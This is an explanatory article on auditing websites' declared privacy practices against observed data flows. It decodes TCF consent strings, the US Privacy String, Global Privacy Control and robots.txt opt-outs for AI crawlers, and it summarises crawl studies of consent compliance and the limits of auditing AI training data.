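# Auditing declared data practices against observed data flows, from website consent strings to AI training data

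## Consent signals, data flows and the idea of comparing them

A website usually loads code from other companies, such as advertising networks, audience-measurement firms and social networks. These third parties receive data about the visit. Privacy laws in Europe and a growing number of American states give the visitor some control over this, and the advertising industry and browser makers have built machine-readable signals that pass the visitor's choices from one company to the next. The most widespread signal is the consent string, a short code that records those choices.

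None of these signals blocks anything, so a company that receives one can obey it or ignore it. Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *Privacy Preference Signals*, class such signals as "soft privacy" because they rely on law and social norms rather than technical guarantees to constrain the recipients. But the signal and much of the resulting traffic both pass through the visitor's browser, so a researcher who controls the browser can record and compare them. This is a declared-versus-observed audit, which compares what a party states about its data practices with behaviour an outsider can record. Similar statements now exist for AI training, where sites publish opt-outs and developers publish accounts of what they trained on. Whether the same kind of audit can test those statements depends on how much of the path from signal to use an outsider can see.

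### From a click to a request

A reader in Paris opens a newspaper's home page and sees a consent banner. The banner comes from a consent management platform, a company the newspaper has hired. According to Aziz and Wilson's *Johnny Still Can’t Opt-out*, the platform's code has at least three functions: displaying the banner, storing the reader's answer as a correctly encoded string, and giving the other companies on the page a way to read that string.

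When the reader clicks "reject", the platform's script writes a string, usually into a cookie, a small record that the browser keeps for a site. An advertising company's script on the same page calls a standard function to get the string. Some recipients cannot run scripts. The owner of a tracking pixel, for instance, which is an invisible image, receives only the browser's request for that image. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) explains that the string can then travel inside the web address of the request, in a parameter named `gdpr_consent`.

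A rejection stops tracking requests on some sites but not on others. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) lists three ways a site can comply: it can send no tracking requests, hold back data collection until the visitor consents, or let collection go ahead with a marker of the visitor's consent status attached. In the third case, the advertising company still receives the visitor's IP address and any cookies the browser sends, along with a string recording the rejection, so honoring the rejection depends on the company discarding the data. Yu and colleagues call this a fundamental design flaw of online advertising. It also means that a request sent after a rejection does not by itself prove a violation to an auditor.

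Yu and colleagues instead count connections to trackers, reasoning that no data can pass without a connection. This holds for the browser's own traffic, but the newspaper's server can pass on data about the visit later without involving the browser. The trade publication PPC Land gives the example of publishers that send visit data to Meta's Conversions API, a server-to-server channel, without telling Meta that the visitor had opted out.

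### What the signals contain

The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is the European advertising industry's voluntary standard for consent strings, run by the trade association IAB Europe. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework* names three kinds of participant: publishers (the site owners), vendors (the third parties) and consent management platforms. Each vendor registers on a public Global Vendor List, where it has a number and declares its purposes for processing data.

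Matte and colleagues print the string `BOX5uluOX5uluCLAAAENB6-AAAAizAAA`, which they found on the French site telerama.fr. It follows version 1.1 of the format, which is simple enough to decode by hand. Each character represents six bits, or a number from 0 to 63.

| Characters | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `B` | version of the format | 1 |
| `OX5ulu` | time of creation | 27 November 2018, 17:24:14 |
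| `OX5ulu` | time of last change | the same |
| `CL` | consent management platform | number 139 |
| `AAA` | platform's software version and banner screen | 0 and 0 |
| `EN` | language of the banner | English |
| `B6` | version of the vendor list | 122 |
| `-AAA` | purposes allowed | 1 to 5 |
| `AizAAA` | vendors allowed | 1 to 556 |

The hyphen stands for 62, which is 111110 in binary. The five ones mean "yes" to each of the five purposes the framework had at the time. The last six characters hold the highest vendor number, 556, and a default of "yes" with no exceptions.

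Today's consent string is longer. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2025) define eleven purposes, including storing information on a device (Purpose 1), creating profiles for personalised advertising (Purpose 3) and measuring how advertisements perform (Purpose 7). They also allow two legal bases, consent and "legitimate interest", which under European data protection law lets a company process some data without asking first. The string therefore keeps separate lists for the two. OneTrust's *IAB TC String Encoder*, documentation from a large consent platform, shows fields for the purposes the visitor consented to, the purposes and vendors that rely on legitimate interest, and the restrictions the publisher imposes.

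Hils and colleagues point out that the "Reject all" button commonly leaves vendors' claims of legitimate interest standing. A visitor who wants to object to them has to use a separate dialog, where the platform offers one. Purpose 1, which covers storing or accessing information on a device, is an exception because vendors have had to rely on consent for it since version 2 of the framework. Visitors also have no choice over "special purposes", such as preventing fraud and delivering the advertisement itself. An auditor who finds a new advertising cookie after a rejection therefore has a stronger case than one who finds only a request.

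Until recently, a zero in the string's legitimate-interest field could mean either that the visitor had objected to a vendor or that the banner had never mentioned the vendor. To remove this ambiguity, strings created after 28 February 2026 must include a list of the vendors that the banner disclosed, according to IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025). An auditor therefore has to decode each string by the rules in force on its date. The deadline for websites to adopt the next version, 2.4, was 23 October 2026. That version appears mainly to revise explanatory texts, judging by IAB Europe's *TCF Policies v5.0.b and Specifications v2.4* (2026).

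California's counterpart has four characters. Aziz and Wilson give the key to the US Privacy String, by which `1YYN` breaks down as follows:

- `1`: the version of the format.
- `Y`: the site has given the visitor notice of the right to opt out.
- `Y`: the visitor has opted out of the sale and sharing of data.
- `N`: the site has not signed the Limited Service Provider Agreement, an industry contract.

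A dash marks a field that does not apply, so `1---` means that the California law does not cover this visitor. The contract behind the last character comes from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the American trade body. According to IAB (2019), it assures publishers that technology companies will keep to a limited set of permitted business purposes once a consumer opts out. The IAB deprecated the string on 31 January 2024, according to the notice in Ecosyste.ms' *USPrivacy*, a copy of the project's documentation, and now recommends the Global Privacy Platform, a common container for consent strings from several jurisdictions. Aziz and Wilson, whose crawls ran from April 2023 to February 2024, used the old format and concentrated on its third character.

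With Global Privacy Control (GPC) the choice starts in the browser. The visitor switches on a setting once, and the browser adds one line to every request it sends:

`Sec-GPC: 1`

*Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines only one value for the `Sec-GPC` header, `1`, and a server that receives `Sec-GPC: 0` must treat the header as absent. Scripts can read the same setting from a browser property, `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`. The browser fixes the value when a page begins to load, so if a crawler turns the setting on halfway through a visit, the change takes effect only on the next page. Third parties on the page receive the header directly from the browser, whatever the consent platform does. Companies further along, such as bidders in an advertising auction, have no direct contact with the browser, and PPC Land notes that someone has to translate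 the header into a string for them. A site may also publish a file, `gpc.json`, to state that it supports GPC. Zimmeck and colleagues intend this as a general statement of awareness and support, not as a description of how the site treats the particular browser that requests the file.

Site owners who want to keep AI crawlers out have mostly used an older and cruder instrument. The file robots.txt sits at the root of a site and lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. A complete one can have three lines:

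```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A user agent is the name a browser or crawler gives for itself. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, and CCBot is the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. The slash covers every address on the site, so these two crawlers may fetch nothing, while a crawler with any other name may fetch everything. The file holds much less information than a TCF string. It has no field for purpose, so an owner who wants to allow search and forbid training must know which crawler serves which purpose. It also has no field for copies a crawler has already taken. Newer formats for training opt-outs try to fill the first gap.

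### The law behind the signals

Signals without a law behind them have a poor record. In the early 2010s, browsers began to offer Do Not Track, a predecessor of GPC that looks almost the same in a request. Hils and colleagues count only nine companies that publicly stated support for it. An older standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, had sites encode their privacy policies so that browsers could compare them with the user's preferences. About 20,000 sites adopted it, but privacy advocates objected that sites faced no consequences for misreporting their practices.

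Today's signals rest on three different rules. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site stores or reads anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the EU's highest court held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not qualify. In California, by contrast, the California Consumer Privacy Act lets companies sell and share data until the visitor opts out. Companies must accept GPC as an opt-out, and the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 over this duty. Training data falls under copyright law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved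 that use. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations, and to publish a summary of their training content. European law thus requires opt-in consent for advertising tracking but allows the mining of copyrighted text unless the rights holder opts out.

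### The comparison in general form

An audit of either kind needs a declaration *D*, an observable behaviour *B*, and a rule *C* that fixes which behaviours are compatible with which declarations. The auditor collects *n* cases in which both *D* and *B* are on record and counts the pairs that fall outside the rule:

*M* = number of cases *i* for which (*D*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ) ∉ *C*

The mismatch rate is *M*/*n*. Suppose a string contains no consent for vendor 50 under Purpose 1, and vendor 50 then sets an advertising cookie. IAB Europe's policies forbid vendors from storing information on a device without consent where the law requires consent, so the pair falls outside *C* and adds one to *M*. If vendor 50 only receives a request with the string attached, the pair may well fall inside *C*.

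The hardest part of comparing consent signals with data flows is defining the rule for what counts as a violation. The policies already supply parts of this rule. A vendor that cannot read a signal must assume that it has no permission. It must not create a signal when no consent platform sent one, and it must forward the signals it receives unaltered. A crawler can test at least some of these requirements. California's law is harder to turn into a rule because it covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than $25 million or dealings in the personal data of 100,000 Californians, and outsiders rarely know these figures. Aziz and Wilson therefore do not call any particular site non-compliant. Matte and colleagues write of "suspected violations" and leave the final judgement to courts.

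The rule also works in one direction only. A company that collects less than its declaration allows has not produced a mismatch.

### Where each chain can break

A user's consent choice can fail to take effect in three ways: the consent platform can write the wrong consent string, the right string can fail to reach a recipient, or the recipient can receive it and ignore it. These failures have the same result for the user, so an audit that examines only the final behaviour cannot identify which one occurred. Aziz and Wilson therefore had their crawler log every script that read or wrote the string, every request, and which scripts had loaded which others.

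The third link is the hardest to observe. Google states that its advertising system switches to "restricted data processing" when the US Privacy String shows an opt-out. According to PPC Land, this mode excludes targeting by interests, demographics or customer lists. An outsider can inspect the cookies and advertisements that come back, but not the data that Google's servers keep.

Four links connect a site's opt-out to an AI developer's published documentation: from the opt-out to the crawler's fetch, from the fetch to a dataset, from the dataset to training, and from training to the documentation. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007, is often the intermediary between site and developer. Anyone can download its archives, which contain billions of pages, and many AI developers train on them; OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on a filtered version. Outsiders can therefore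 inspect these archives, which is rare for training datasets. Because Common Crawl does the fetching, a developer can train on a newspaper's articles even if its own crawler never visited the newspaper's site. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, today also does not remove the newspaper's pages from older archives.

| Link | How it can fail | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Web: choice to string | the platform records consent after a refusal | all of it, in the browser |
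| Web: string to recipient | the string never arrives, or arrives altered | transfers through the browser, but not between servers |
| Web: recipient to behaviour | the company keeps or uses the data anyway | traces: cookies, further requests, advertisements |
| AI: opt-out to fetch | a crawler fetches a page that the site has barred | requests to one's own server, if the crawler gives its true name |
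| AI: fetch to dataset | a barred page enters the collection | the contents, where the dataset is public |
| AI: dataset to training | the developer trains on text that it should have left out | nothing directly; statistical tests on the model give indirect evidence |
| AI: training to documentation | the account leaves out or misdescribes a source | the documentation, but not the training |

On the web, auditors can observe the chain best at its start, in a browser they control. Outside auditors have no equivalent for AI training, because no single machine they control handles both the opt-out and the use of the text.

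### Two declarations, two kinds of mismatch

The AI case also has two declarations by different parties. The site uses an opt-out to declare what it permits, and the developer documents what it did. On the web, vendors similarly declare their purposes on the Global Vendor List, but a program can compare the list with a consent string because both use the same numbers for purposes and vendors. A robots.txt file and a developer's account of its training data have no such shared numbering.

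Whether a developer's documentation is accurate is also a separate question from whether the developer respected opt-outs. Suppose a newspaper puts up the three-line file above in 2024, and a developer trains a model in 2025 on a Common Crawl archive from 2022 that contains the newspaper's articles. The developer's documentation names that archive, so it is accurate. Whether the developer has gone against the opt-out depends on the rule *C*. There is a mismatch if an opt-out extends to any later training, but not if it binds only later fetching. Now suppose another developer's documentation lists only licensed books, but the developer also trained on a hobbyist's site that has no robots.txt. An audit that checked only opt-outs would pass this developer despite its false documentation, because it overrode no opt-out.

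## Crawls that check what sites declare

In the simplest audits, a crawler visits a site, reads what the site declares and compares it with a second record, such as the visitor's click or the cookies in the browser. Some early audits examined the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard sites used to encode their privacy policies for browsers to read.

### P3P compact policies

P3P had a short form, the compact policy, which a site could send with a cookie. It consisted of tokens of three or four characters. `TEL`, for example, declared that the site used the data for telemarketing, and `NID` that it collected no identifiable data. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 rejected a third party's cookie if it came without a compact policy, or if the tokens disclosed that the company collected personal data without offering a choice. Third parties therefore needed a compact policy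 to get their cookies accepted, but the browser could not check whether the policy was true.

One early proposal for exploiting this was to write a policy that would pass the filter but include an extra token meaning roughly "just kidding", which Internet Explorer would ignore. Cranor (2002), writing on a P3P mailing list, objected that under the specification, unknown tokens do not change the meaning of the rest of the policy. A site that used the trick would still be making a statement about its privacy practices, and American regulators would probably consider that statement deceptive.

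Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. They looked for errors within the policies themselves, because checking each one against the site's real practices would have meant reading thousands of privacy policies, which could also be inaccurate. Their scripts flagged nonexistent tokens, missing required categories, and contradictory tokens. A policy with `TEL`, for instance, must also contain `PHY`, the token for physical contact details, because that category includes telephone numbers.

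Of the policies checked, 11,176 (34%) contained at least one error. The share falls to 24% when counted by domain, because some hosting companies repeated a faulty policy across many sites. One host, tripod.com, accounted for 23% of the faulty policies.

Some errors were plainly typing mistakes, such as `OPT` for `OTP`, but Amazon's entire policy was the invented token `AMZN`, and Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`. The string `CAO PSA OUR`, which leaves out what data the site collects and how long it keeps them, appeared 2,756 times. Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's support site, which recommended it as a workaround for a problem with framed pages. Internet Explorer let about 98% of the faulty policies through because it searched only for objectionable combinations of tokens and did not check whether a policy was complete.

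These tests could not catch a false policy that was well formed. A blog post from the publisher O'Reilly offered one that would let a cookie survive "any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times in the sample and contained none of the errors the scripts looked for. Leon and colleagues manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. They could find no readable privacy policy on fifteen, and none of the other fifteen had one that matched the tokens. The 34% is therefore a lower bound on misstatement. Outside certification did not help much. Of the 391 sites with both a compact policy and a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe, 134 had errors.

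### Reading the consent string

A compact policy describes what a site does with data, which an outsider rarely knows, but a consent string describes what the visitor chose. An auditor who acts as the visitor therefore knows exactly what the string should contain. Matte and colleagues tested sites under the TCF this way in September 2019.

The researchers used a popularity ranking to select up to 1,000 sites from each of 31 European country domains, and from .com, .org and .eu, for a total of 28,257. They skipped 3,633 sites that barred crawlers in robots.txt and could not reach another 1,675. The crawler visited the remaining 22,949, the number later studies cite, although the paper's abstract describes all 28,257 as "crawled".

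The crawler could detect a TCF banner without interpreting the page's content, because the version of the framework then in use required every consent management platform to provide a function named `__cmp()`. The crawler waited for each page to load, paused for three seconds and checked for the function. It found it on 1,426 sites, or 6.2%.

The crawler then called the function from the page itself and from inside third-party frames, as an advertising script would, and decoded the string it returned. It also read a cookie that several platforms shared and logged every outgoing request that carried a string.

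On the first visit the crawler clicked nothing, so any purpose marked "yes" in the string was false. The framework does not standardise how banners look, so the researchers refused consent by hand on 560 sites in languages they spoke and let the crawler read the result. They counted a refusal as ignored only if the string still allowed all five purposes, since a site might claim a legal basis other than consent for some of them. Three people cross-checked a sample of the answers, and where they disagreed the researchers kept the result with the fewest violations.

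| Suspected violation | Sites tested | Sites found |
|---|---|---|
| string records consent before any choice | 1,426 | 141 (9.9%) |
| banner offers no way to refuse | 560 | 38 (6.8%) |
| banner has options selected in advance | 508 | 236 (46.5%) |
| string records full consent after a refusal | 508 | 27 (5.3%) |
| at least one of these | 560 | 304 (54.3%) |

The smaller base of 508 excludes the sites with no way to refuse and 14 with missing or broken banners. Most of the 54% comes from preselected options. Preselection makes consent invalid under European law, but it is part of the banner's design, and the string may still accurately record what the visitor clicked. The false records are those from the 141 sites and the 27 sites. Another 34 sites recorded between one and four purposes after a refusal, but Matte and colleagues did not count them.

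Identifying who wrote a false string is harder. Among the sites the researchers tested by hand, 37 of the 50 that used OneTrust's platform recorded consent too early, against 6 of the 174 that used Quantcast's. This difference suggests that the platforms are responsible, but results also varied between customers of the same platform, because site owners can choose and customise their banners. Some strings had no clear author. On 48 sites, requests to third parties carried a string that named a different platform from the one on the page, and on 11 of these the platform number in the string did not exist. On 69 sites, requests carried a positive string before the user had made any choice, although the crawler had found no such string through the platform's function or in the shared cookie.

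### Refusals and withdrawals under later versions

Later crawls found fewer false records of consent after a refusal. In *A Study of GDPR Compliance under the Transparency and Consent Framework*, Smith, Torres-Agüero and colleagues (2024) tested sites' compliance with version 2.1 of the framework in May and June 2023. Their crawler recognised the banners of major consent platforms, automatically declined consent on 2,230 sites, and then searched cookies and requests for consent strings. It found that 48 sites (2.2%) broke the framework's rules. Of these, 32 recorded consent that the crawler had refused, and 16 claimed legitimate interest for Purpose 1, storing information on a device, which the framework allows only with consent.

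The sample limits how well this figure generalizes to the web. Of the 2,230 sites, 1,933 used one platform, Didomi, and none of those recorded false consent. Among the other 297 sites, the violation rate was 11%, nearly all of it from a Polish platform, Ringier Axel Springer Polska, which recorded false consent on all 29 of its sites. The sample also includes only sites where the crawler managed to refuse consent, so it misses sites with obstructive or unusual banners.

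Even a correct consent string could leave vendors with permission to process data after a visitor declined. Of the 2,182 sites that followed the rules, 72.8% still claimed legitimate interest for at least one purpose. In the whole sample, 46% of sites claimed it for building advertising profiles. Version 2.2 of the Transparency and Consent Framework, compulsory since November 2023, no longer accepts legitimate interest for personalised advertising or content.

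The GDPR also lets visitors withdraw consent at any time, and companies that received the earlier consent then need to know about the withdrawal. In *Johnny Can’t Revoke Consent Either* (2025), Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues studied withdrawal on 281 sites that used the TCF or OneTrust's platform. A researcher accepted all cookies on each site, looked for a way to withdraw, and withdrew. In a separate clean session, the researcher refused from the start. During these visits, the browser logged the stored consent strings, the scripts that asked for them, and the strings in requests and responses.

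Withdrawal failed more often than refusal. On sites with the TCF, the platform's function still reported consent after a refusal on 2 of 150 sites, but after a withdrawal on 17 of 136. In 15 of those 17 cases, the string had not changed. When strings in cookies and other browser storage are included, 22 of the 136 sites still had a record of consent in at least one place after withdrawal. Some sites held conflicting records. On reuters.com, the function correctly reported a withdrawal, while a second copy in the browser's storage still showed consent.

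Errors were far more common in passing the string to third parties. On 101 of the 136 sites, at least one third party received the visitor's acceptance in a request but received no update after the withdrawal. On 45 of these sites, the update reached none of the third parties that had received the acceptance. Google's DoubleClick and the advertising firm Criteo were among the companies that most often received no update.

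This measure probably overstates the failure. A script can ask the consent platform to notify it of changes, and the crawler could not track those notifications. It therefore could not distinguish a company that learned of the withdrawal this way and stopped sending requests from one that was never told. But on 68 of the 101 sites, third parties counted as uninformed set cookies, which suggests they had not stopped.

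### Turning prose into a testable claim

Most sites do not use the TCF, and their cookie notices explain in prose what the cookies are for. AI developers also describe their training data in prose, so an audit of those descriptions would likewise have to start by turning the text into claims that observations can contradict.

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, did this for sites popular in 15 countries. Their list had 97,090 sites, and the crawler successfully visited 85,443 of them in eleven languages. Unlike Matte and colleagues, they ignored robots.txt, which they take to be meant for search engines and not for research crawlers. The procedure reduces each notice to a yes or no:

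1. The crawler finds the notice. It gathers page elements that a public blocking list identifies as cookie notices, or that sit on top of the rest of the page, and looks for one with the word "cookie" in a sentence that has a verb.
2. It clicks through the notice to a depth of two layers and saves the text, which software translates into English where necessary.
3. A language model reads the text sentence by sentence and labels each one by whether it mentions analytics or advertising. This category includes profiling, customised content and social media features. A single such sentence is enough for the site to count as having declared the purpose.
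4. Another model sorts the site's cookies by features such as their names, expiry dates and contents. If at least two look like advertising or analytics cookies, the site counts as using them.
5. A site that uses such cookies without having declared the purpose is a mismatch.

A third model recognises buttons, so that the crawler can distinguish "reject" from "settings". The researchers tested each model on labelled examples that were not in its training data.

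| Model | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| purposes in sentences | 1,171 sentences | 97.6% |
| buttons and links | 2,353 short texts | 95.1% |
| use of advertising or analytics cookies | about 270,000 cookies | 92.9% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 163 of the 1,171 sentences mentioned analytics or advertising, and a model that labelled every sentence "no" would have scored 86%. A test of the whole procedure is a better guide. The researchers checked 500 random sites by hand and found 85 with undeclared purposes. The automated procedure caught 77 of these and wrongly flagged two other sites.

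It achieved this partly by using only two broad categories of purpose. The sentences came from an earlier dataset in which five legal and technical annotators had sorted purposes into finer categories, with substantial but imperfect agreement. Bouhoula and colleagues merged these into two because there were so few examples. As a result, a notice that mentions only analytics still passes when the site also sets advertising cookies. Finer categories would catch this case, but people and models would label sentences less consistently.

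Many notices are vague, saying something like "This website uses cookies to improve user experience." The procedure treats this as declaring neither analytics nor advertising, so a site that says it and sets advertising cookies counts as a mismatch. Bouhoula and colleagues argue that consent to such a vague statement would be invalid anyway. Their legal argument is sound, but their count of undeclared purposes still combines notices that don't mention tracking with notices that refer to it only vaguely.

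With these rules, 26.1% of the 48,843 sites with a notice used advertising or analytics cookies without declaring the purpose in the notice's opening text. The share fell to 20.5% when the crawler also read the notice's settings pages. An auditor who reads only the most prominent statement will therefore report some practices as undeclared when a longer document does declare them.

Auditors may find that sites with more complete declarations handle refusals worse. Among sites in a country's top 1,000, 16% had undeclared purposes, compared with 35% in the least popular group that the researchers tested. But of the sites that offered a reject button, 70% in the top group set advertising or analytics cookies after the crawler clicked it, compared with 57% in the least popular group. Popular sites may have both better lawyers and more advertising partners, though the study did not test this explanation.

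### Correct strings and continued tracking

Bouhoula and colleagues also ran their cookie test on sites that use the TCF. Matte and colleagues had studied such sites by reading their consent strings, and the two methods gave very different rates.

| When the crawler looked | Consent in the string (Matte and colleagues) | Advertising or analytics cookies (Bouhoula and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| before any choice | 10% of 1,426 sites | 85.6% of 9,132 sites |
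| after a refusal | 5% of 508 sites | 81.9% of 2,548 sites |

The two samples were taken more than three years apart, and Bouhoula and colleagues suggest that more cautious platforms may have left the framework in the meantime because of its legal troubles in Belgium. But they attribute the gap mainly to what each study measured. A consent string can record a refusal correctly while companies on the same page set cookies anyway.

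Smith and colleagues checked both consent strings and cookies on the same sites. They counted only cookies that Cookiepedia, a public database, lists as used for targeting or advertising. These cookies appeared on 83% of sites with a false or improper string, so a wrong record does seem to matter. But they also appeared on 60% of sites whose strings followed the rules and claimed legitimate interest, and on 31% of sites whose strings gave no permission for any purpose. The last group is the clearest contradiction, because no legal basis in the string covers those cookies. The true shares may be higher, since Cookiepedia has no description for many cookies. Across the whole sample, targeting or advertising cookies appeared on 52% of sites after a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues found a share of 82% in their test, but they also counted analytics cookies.

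Phone apps show a similar split. On Android, an app with the TCF saves the user's choices in a file on the phone. Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID*, downloaded 4,482 popular apps to an emulated phone and found the TCF in 576. They operated the banners automatically, then routed the apps' traffic through a program that decrypted it and searched it for personal data, mainly the phone's advertising ID, a unique number that advertisers use to build profiles.

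The stored records had few problems. None of the apps claimed legitimate interest for a purpose where version 2.2 forbids it. Fifteen apps saved the choice only if the user agreed to everything, and otherwise showed the banner again at every launch. But refusing consent made little difference to whether apps sent out the advertising ID. Morel and colleagues left each of 550 apps idle for 40 seconds after the choice was stored, and 66.2% of the apps sent out the ID after a refusal of all purposes, compared with 66.7% after full acceptance.

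In a second test, with 513 apps, 55.3% sent the ID before the user had confirmed any choice. In the 20 seconds after the choice, 28.2% sent it if the user had refused and 42.3% if the user had accepted. Refusing had some effect in the short run, but by then many apps had already sent the ID. The researchers searched only for the ID in plain form, so they would have missed any app that scrambled it first. The apps also ran on an emulated phone, and some may behave differently on a real one.

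Refusal also had a partial effect on the web. On the sites where Matte and colleagues could refuse, a page made on average 23 requests to known trackers before any choice, 29 after a refusal and 40 after an acceptance. The increase after a refusal surprised them. They suspect that some scripts wait for the visitor to answer the banner, either way, before loading more content.

None of these crawls could follow the data beyond the first recipient. Smith and colleagues could see whether a third party received a string intact, but not what that party's own partners received. Morel and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook, the most frequent destination in the Android study, used or deleted the advertising IDs of users who had refused.

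## Experiments that send an opt-out and watch the traffic

To measure the effect of an opt-out, an auditor has to compare visits to the same site with and without one. An advertising cookie found after a refusal shows that the refusal didn't stop that cookie, but the site might have set ten such cookies for a visitor who accepted. A paired crawl makes the comparison for thousands of sites, sending an opt-out signal on one visit and none on the other.

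The European crawls had to find and operate a consent banner, and lost the sites where this failed. Sending a signal also avoids this problem. A browser with Global Privacy Control (GPC) sends every site the same signal, so the auditor knows the visitor's choice on every site in the sample, including those with no banner.

Let *T*ᵢ(1) be the number of tracking requests on site *i* when the crawler opts out, and *T*ᵢ(0) the number when it does not. The average effect over *n* sites is

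*E* = (1/*n*) Σ [*T*ᵢ(1) − *T*ᵢ(0)]

A negative *E* means opting out reduces tracking. A site that goes from 30 requests to 5 has responded to the signal, although the remaining 5 may still be illegal. If the site sends 30 both times, it has not visibly responded.

Traffic varies between visits, however, because automated auctions choose many of the advertisements each time a page loads. A careful experiment therefore repeats the visit without the opt-out signal to measure how much the traffic varies on its own. Site owners can use the same approach when they change their robots.txt file and watch how AI crawlers react.

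### Four crawls from California

Aziz and Wilson ran four crawls of the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco, a website ranking for researchers. They stopped at 10,000 because less popular sites probably have too few Californian visitors for the state's privacy law to apply.

| Crawl | Date | Opt-out sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2023 | none |
| 2 | February 2024 | US Privacy String `1YYN` |
| 3 | December 2023 | GPC |
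| 4 | January 2024 | none |

The crawler ran Chrome on rented servers with Californian IP addresses. It opened each home page, scrolled to the bottom and waited 25 seconds, then did the same for nine random links within the site. It did not click any banners or "Do Not Sell" links. It also ignored robots.txt, since a site could otherwise hide bad behaviour by barring crawlers.

Sites that use the IAB's Californian framework provide a function, `__uspapi()`, that returns the visitor's string to any script that calls it. Most sites have no such function, so in Crawl 2 the crawler inserted its own version before each page loaded and locked it so that no other script could replace it. This version always returned `1YYN`, meaning that the visitor had opted out. Whenever a script called the function or tried to overwrite it, the crawler logged an error recording the script's origin. The insertion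 worked on 9,982 of the 10,000 sites.

The two kinds of opt-out test different steps. Under GPC, the site must convert the browser's signal into a string for its partners. When the crawler inserts the function, it does this step correctly for the site, so any remaining failure lies with the third parties.

Aziz and Wilson traced who passed the string to whom using their log of which items on a page had loaded which others. A newspaper's page might load an advertising exchange's script, which loads a bidder's script, which loads a tracking pixel, forming one chain. If only the exchange's request carries the string, the string got no further than the exchange. The researchers kept the chains that matched public lists of advertisers and trackers or that ended in an invisible one-pixel image.

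### Where the string got lost

In Crawl 1, 821 sites (8.2%) offered the function, although 68% of all sites loaded something from an advertising or analytics company. The framework is voluntary and the law does not cover every site, so a missing function is not in itself a violation, but it means third parties cannot read a visitor's opt-out from the site.

In Crawl 2, scripts from 2,631 advertising and analytics domains ran on at least one site, but about 90% of these domains never called the function to read the opt-out. Of the 257 that did, only 48.6% called it every time their script loaded. Aziz and Wilson suggest that some scripts run before the function exists, but this is unlikely to explain the result in this crawl because the crawler installed the function before the page loaded. Their other suggestion, that sites still load old versions of some scripts, fits better.

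The 90% figure counts an obscure tracker the same as Google, but the largest companies did read the string. Google Tag Manager called the function on 2,218 sites, Google's DoubleClick on 1,275 and the advertising firm Criteo on 829. Third parties asked for the string on 3,590 sites, more than four times as many as normally offer it, so most of those sites had no way to send an opt-out that third parties were ready to read.

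Companies seldom passed the string on. The 821 sites in Crawl 1 produced 1,214,540 advertising and analytics chains, and 218,541 of them (17.9%) carried the string in at least one request. Most of these carried it exactly once, although the median chain had a length of five. Of the fifteen sender-receiver pairs that exchanged the string most often, nine were within one company, and in six of those nine a domain sent the string to itself.

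The crawler had not opted out in Crawl 1, so the 17.9% measures how widely the string is shared, regardless of what it records. The other recipients may still have known the visitor's choice, because a script on the page can call the function itself. A tracking pixel cannot call it, so it depends on the string in the request. But among pairs of domains where one loaded a tracking pixel from the other, 93.3% never exchanged the string.

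In Crawl 2, 15.9% of the requests that carried a string had a value other than `1YYN`, although the function on the page returned only that value. The senders may have read an old copy from elsewhere in the browser, or attached a default without calling the function. Senders also used many names for the parameter besides the standard `us_privacy`, including `ccpa`, `usp_consent` and `uspString`. A recipient that checks only for the standard name will miss strings sent under the others.

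### What opting out changed

With GPC switched on, 380 of the 825 sites that offered the function (46.1%) recorded an opt-out. Without the signal, 24 of 821 (2.9%) did. The difference of about 43 percentage points is good evidence that some sites responded to the signal, but more than half did not.

Tracking barely fell. Aziz and Wilson plotted requests to twenty large advertising and analytics domains, and under GPC only the advertising company Outbrain received noticeably fewer. The inserted string reached more third parties than GPC did, but only four of the twenty domains received an opt-out string in more than 20% of their requests. For Facebook and several Google services, the share was below 1%.

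The researchers then counted tracking pixels on the 793 sites that offered the function and appeared in all four crawls. Neither the crawl with the inserted opt-out nor Crawl 4, the repeat without an opt-out, differed from Crawl 1 by a statistically significant amount. The GPC crawl did differ significantly, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers attributed the small changes to natural variation in how many pixels a site loads.

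Some of the crawls were several months apart, which makes comparing them less reliable than comparing two visits on the same day. The inserted function also bypassed the site's own consent platform, which might have blocked trackers if the crawler had opted out through it. The GPC crawl avoids this problem, and its result was almost the same. More importantly, companies can keep receiving requests but discard the data, which the crawls could not detect. Some may also be "service providers" to the site, which Californian law allows to keep storing users' data after an opt-out.

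Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, followed a larger set of 11,708 sites. Their crawler sent a GPC signal and then read four privacy strings: the US Privacy String, its successor the Global Privacy Platform string, the `OptanonConsent` cookie and the file `gpc.json`. About a third of the sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing personal data had at least one of these. A site passed only if each of its strings recorded the opt-out.

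| Crawl | Sites with at least one string | Opt-out recorded in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3,226 | 1,411 (44%) |
| February 2024 | 3,402 | 1,473 (43%) |
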